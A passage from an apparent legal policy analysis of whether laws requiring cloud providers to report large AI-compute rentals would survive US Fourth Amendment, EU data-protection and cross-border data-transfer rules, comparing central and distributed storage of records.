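Payment data fall on the permitted side of Lu's line if a court considers each record separately. Opponents could reply that a database of every large rental reveals far more than any one bill. Officials could use several years of records to reconstruct the research programme of a developer they had never suspected of anything. The majorities in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were worried about this kind of retrospective surveillance. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it had looked at only two hours of data, but the majority thought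 this hardly mattered when officials could choose those hours from an all-encompassing database.

Some judges have also doubted the older cases. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote in *Shultz* that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, and the majority needed both their votes. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch asked why people should expect privacy in location data but not in bank records, and rejected the third-party doctrine altogether. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, concludes that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information.

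Providers can also object on their own behalf. In 2019, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their hosts every month, because the companies would probably succeed in arguing that the law violated their Fourth Amendment rights. A law requiring monthly reports from cloud providers would be similar and could face the same objection.

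These objections probably would not defeat a narrow compute-reporting law. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protected individuals who can hardly avoid using a phone. A company chooses to rent thousands of chips, and US courts give companies less privacy protection than individuals. A uniform report on very large rentals is also close to what the courts upheld in *Shultz* and the ownership case. This argument weakens as the reporting threshold falls, because the reports would cover many more small companies and perhaps some individual researchers at about $840,000, the level needed to catch small parts of a divided run.

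The information that the law most readily permits is weak evidence of training, a trade-off between privacy and usefulness that Lu acknowledges. A suspicious payment might not justify a warrant to examine the customer's code, since a judge would need to find a "fair probability" that the search would turn up evidence of a crime. In the example with 50,000 customers, fewer than one in a hundred flagged files was a real case. On the shorter list, nearly one in five was, which might still be too few for a warrant. The authority would need further evidence, such as power readings or an employee's report.

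### How the storage methods compare

| Legal test | Central database | Records stay with providers |
|---|---|---|
| EU necessity | Hard to justify if another method would find the same runs | Easier, because the authority receives less |
| EU purpose limitation | Officials could easily put the data to new uses | A new use requires new questions to providers |
| EU storage limitation | The authority can delete everything on one date | Every provider must delete its own copy on time |
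| US Fourth Amendment | Uniform reports resemble those in *Shultz* | Providers may be entitled to a review before they answer |

EU law therefore tends to favour distributed storage, but leaving the records with providers does not exempt a law from the court's rulings on bulk retention. Those rulings concerned data that telecoms companies kept themselves. A law that made every cloud company keep customer records for several years, in case an official asked for them, could face the same objection.

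US constitutional law poses fewer obstacles to a central database. If providers stored the records themselves, the authority would have to question them repeatedly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. If compute providers had a right to such review, a two-stage search that already takes a month could take longer.

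A pseudonymous index would work rather like the procedure in *Chatrie*, where Google first gave the police anonymous location data, then more data on fewer phones, and finally names. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether that procedure was valid, but Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the last two steps were invalid because the police could choose whom to investigate without a judge's approval. A compute authority could avoid this problem by fixing a threshold in advance, such as 100 units, and asking a judge to approve each request for a name. The third-party doctrine may make these safeguards unnecessary today, but they would make the system legally safer if the courts narrowed the doctrine further.

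The index might also reduce the authority's duties under the GDPR. In September 2025, the EU court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. An authority with the power to demand names would struggle to use that argument, but a separate organisation that only added up the totals might succeed.

Encrypted matching has the strongest case under the necessity test, but it would still process personal data about owners below the threshold. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU court treated automated analysis of everyone's telecoms data as a serious interference, even before an official looked at any individual's records.

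### Sending reports to another country

Suppose a French investor rents chips in Ireland, and an American authority wants the Irish provider's records. Under the GDPR, the provider needs a recognised legal basis to send personal data abroad, such as an international agreement with adequate safeguards. An order from the American authority is not enough by itself. The law also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but regulators interpret this exception narrowly, so it would be a poor basis for monthly reports.

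The current arrangement for transferring commercial data from the EU to the United States would not help much, because it covers American companies that sign up to its rules and excludes government agencies. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU court struck down an earlier arrangement because US intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. Compute records could raise the same concern if an American authority shared them with intelligence agencies.

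The best precedent may be a 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States that allows the US Treasury to obtain bulk records of international bank transfers to investigate terrorist financing. Europol checks each request before the data leave Europe, and the Treasury must delete unused data within five years. But every search must start from evidence that a particular person has a link to terrorism, and the agreement forbids data mining. An authority with the same restrictions could check a known suspect's payments but not search for unknown owners who had bought more than 10^26 FLOP.

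Distributed storage would reduce how much data crosses borders. Each country could add up its own providers' records and share only the totals that exceed an agreed level, using shared identifiers for the owners. An international central database would be much harder to reconcile with EU law, partly because *Tele2 Sverige* required telecoms companies to keep their retained data within the EU.

Company data that fall outside the GDPR can also be difficult to transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. A Chinese cloud provider willing to answer a foreign authority's question might therefore be unable to, and the authority would need an agreement with the Chinese government to get the records.
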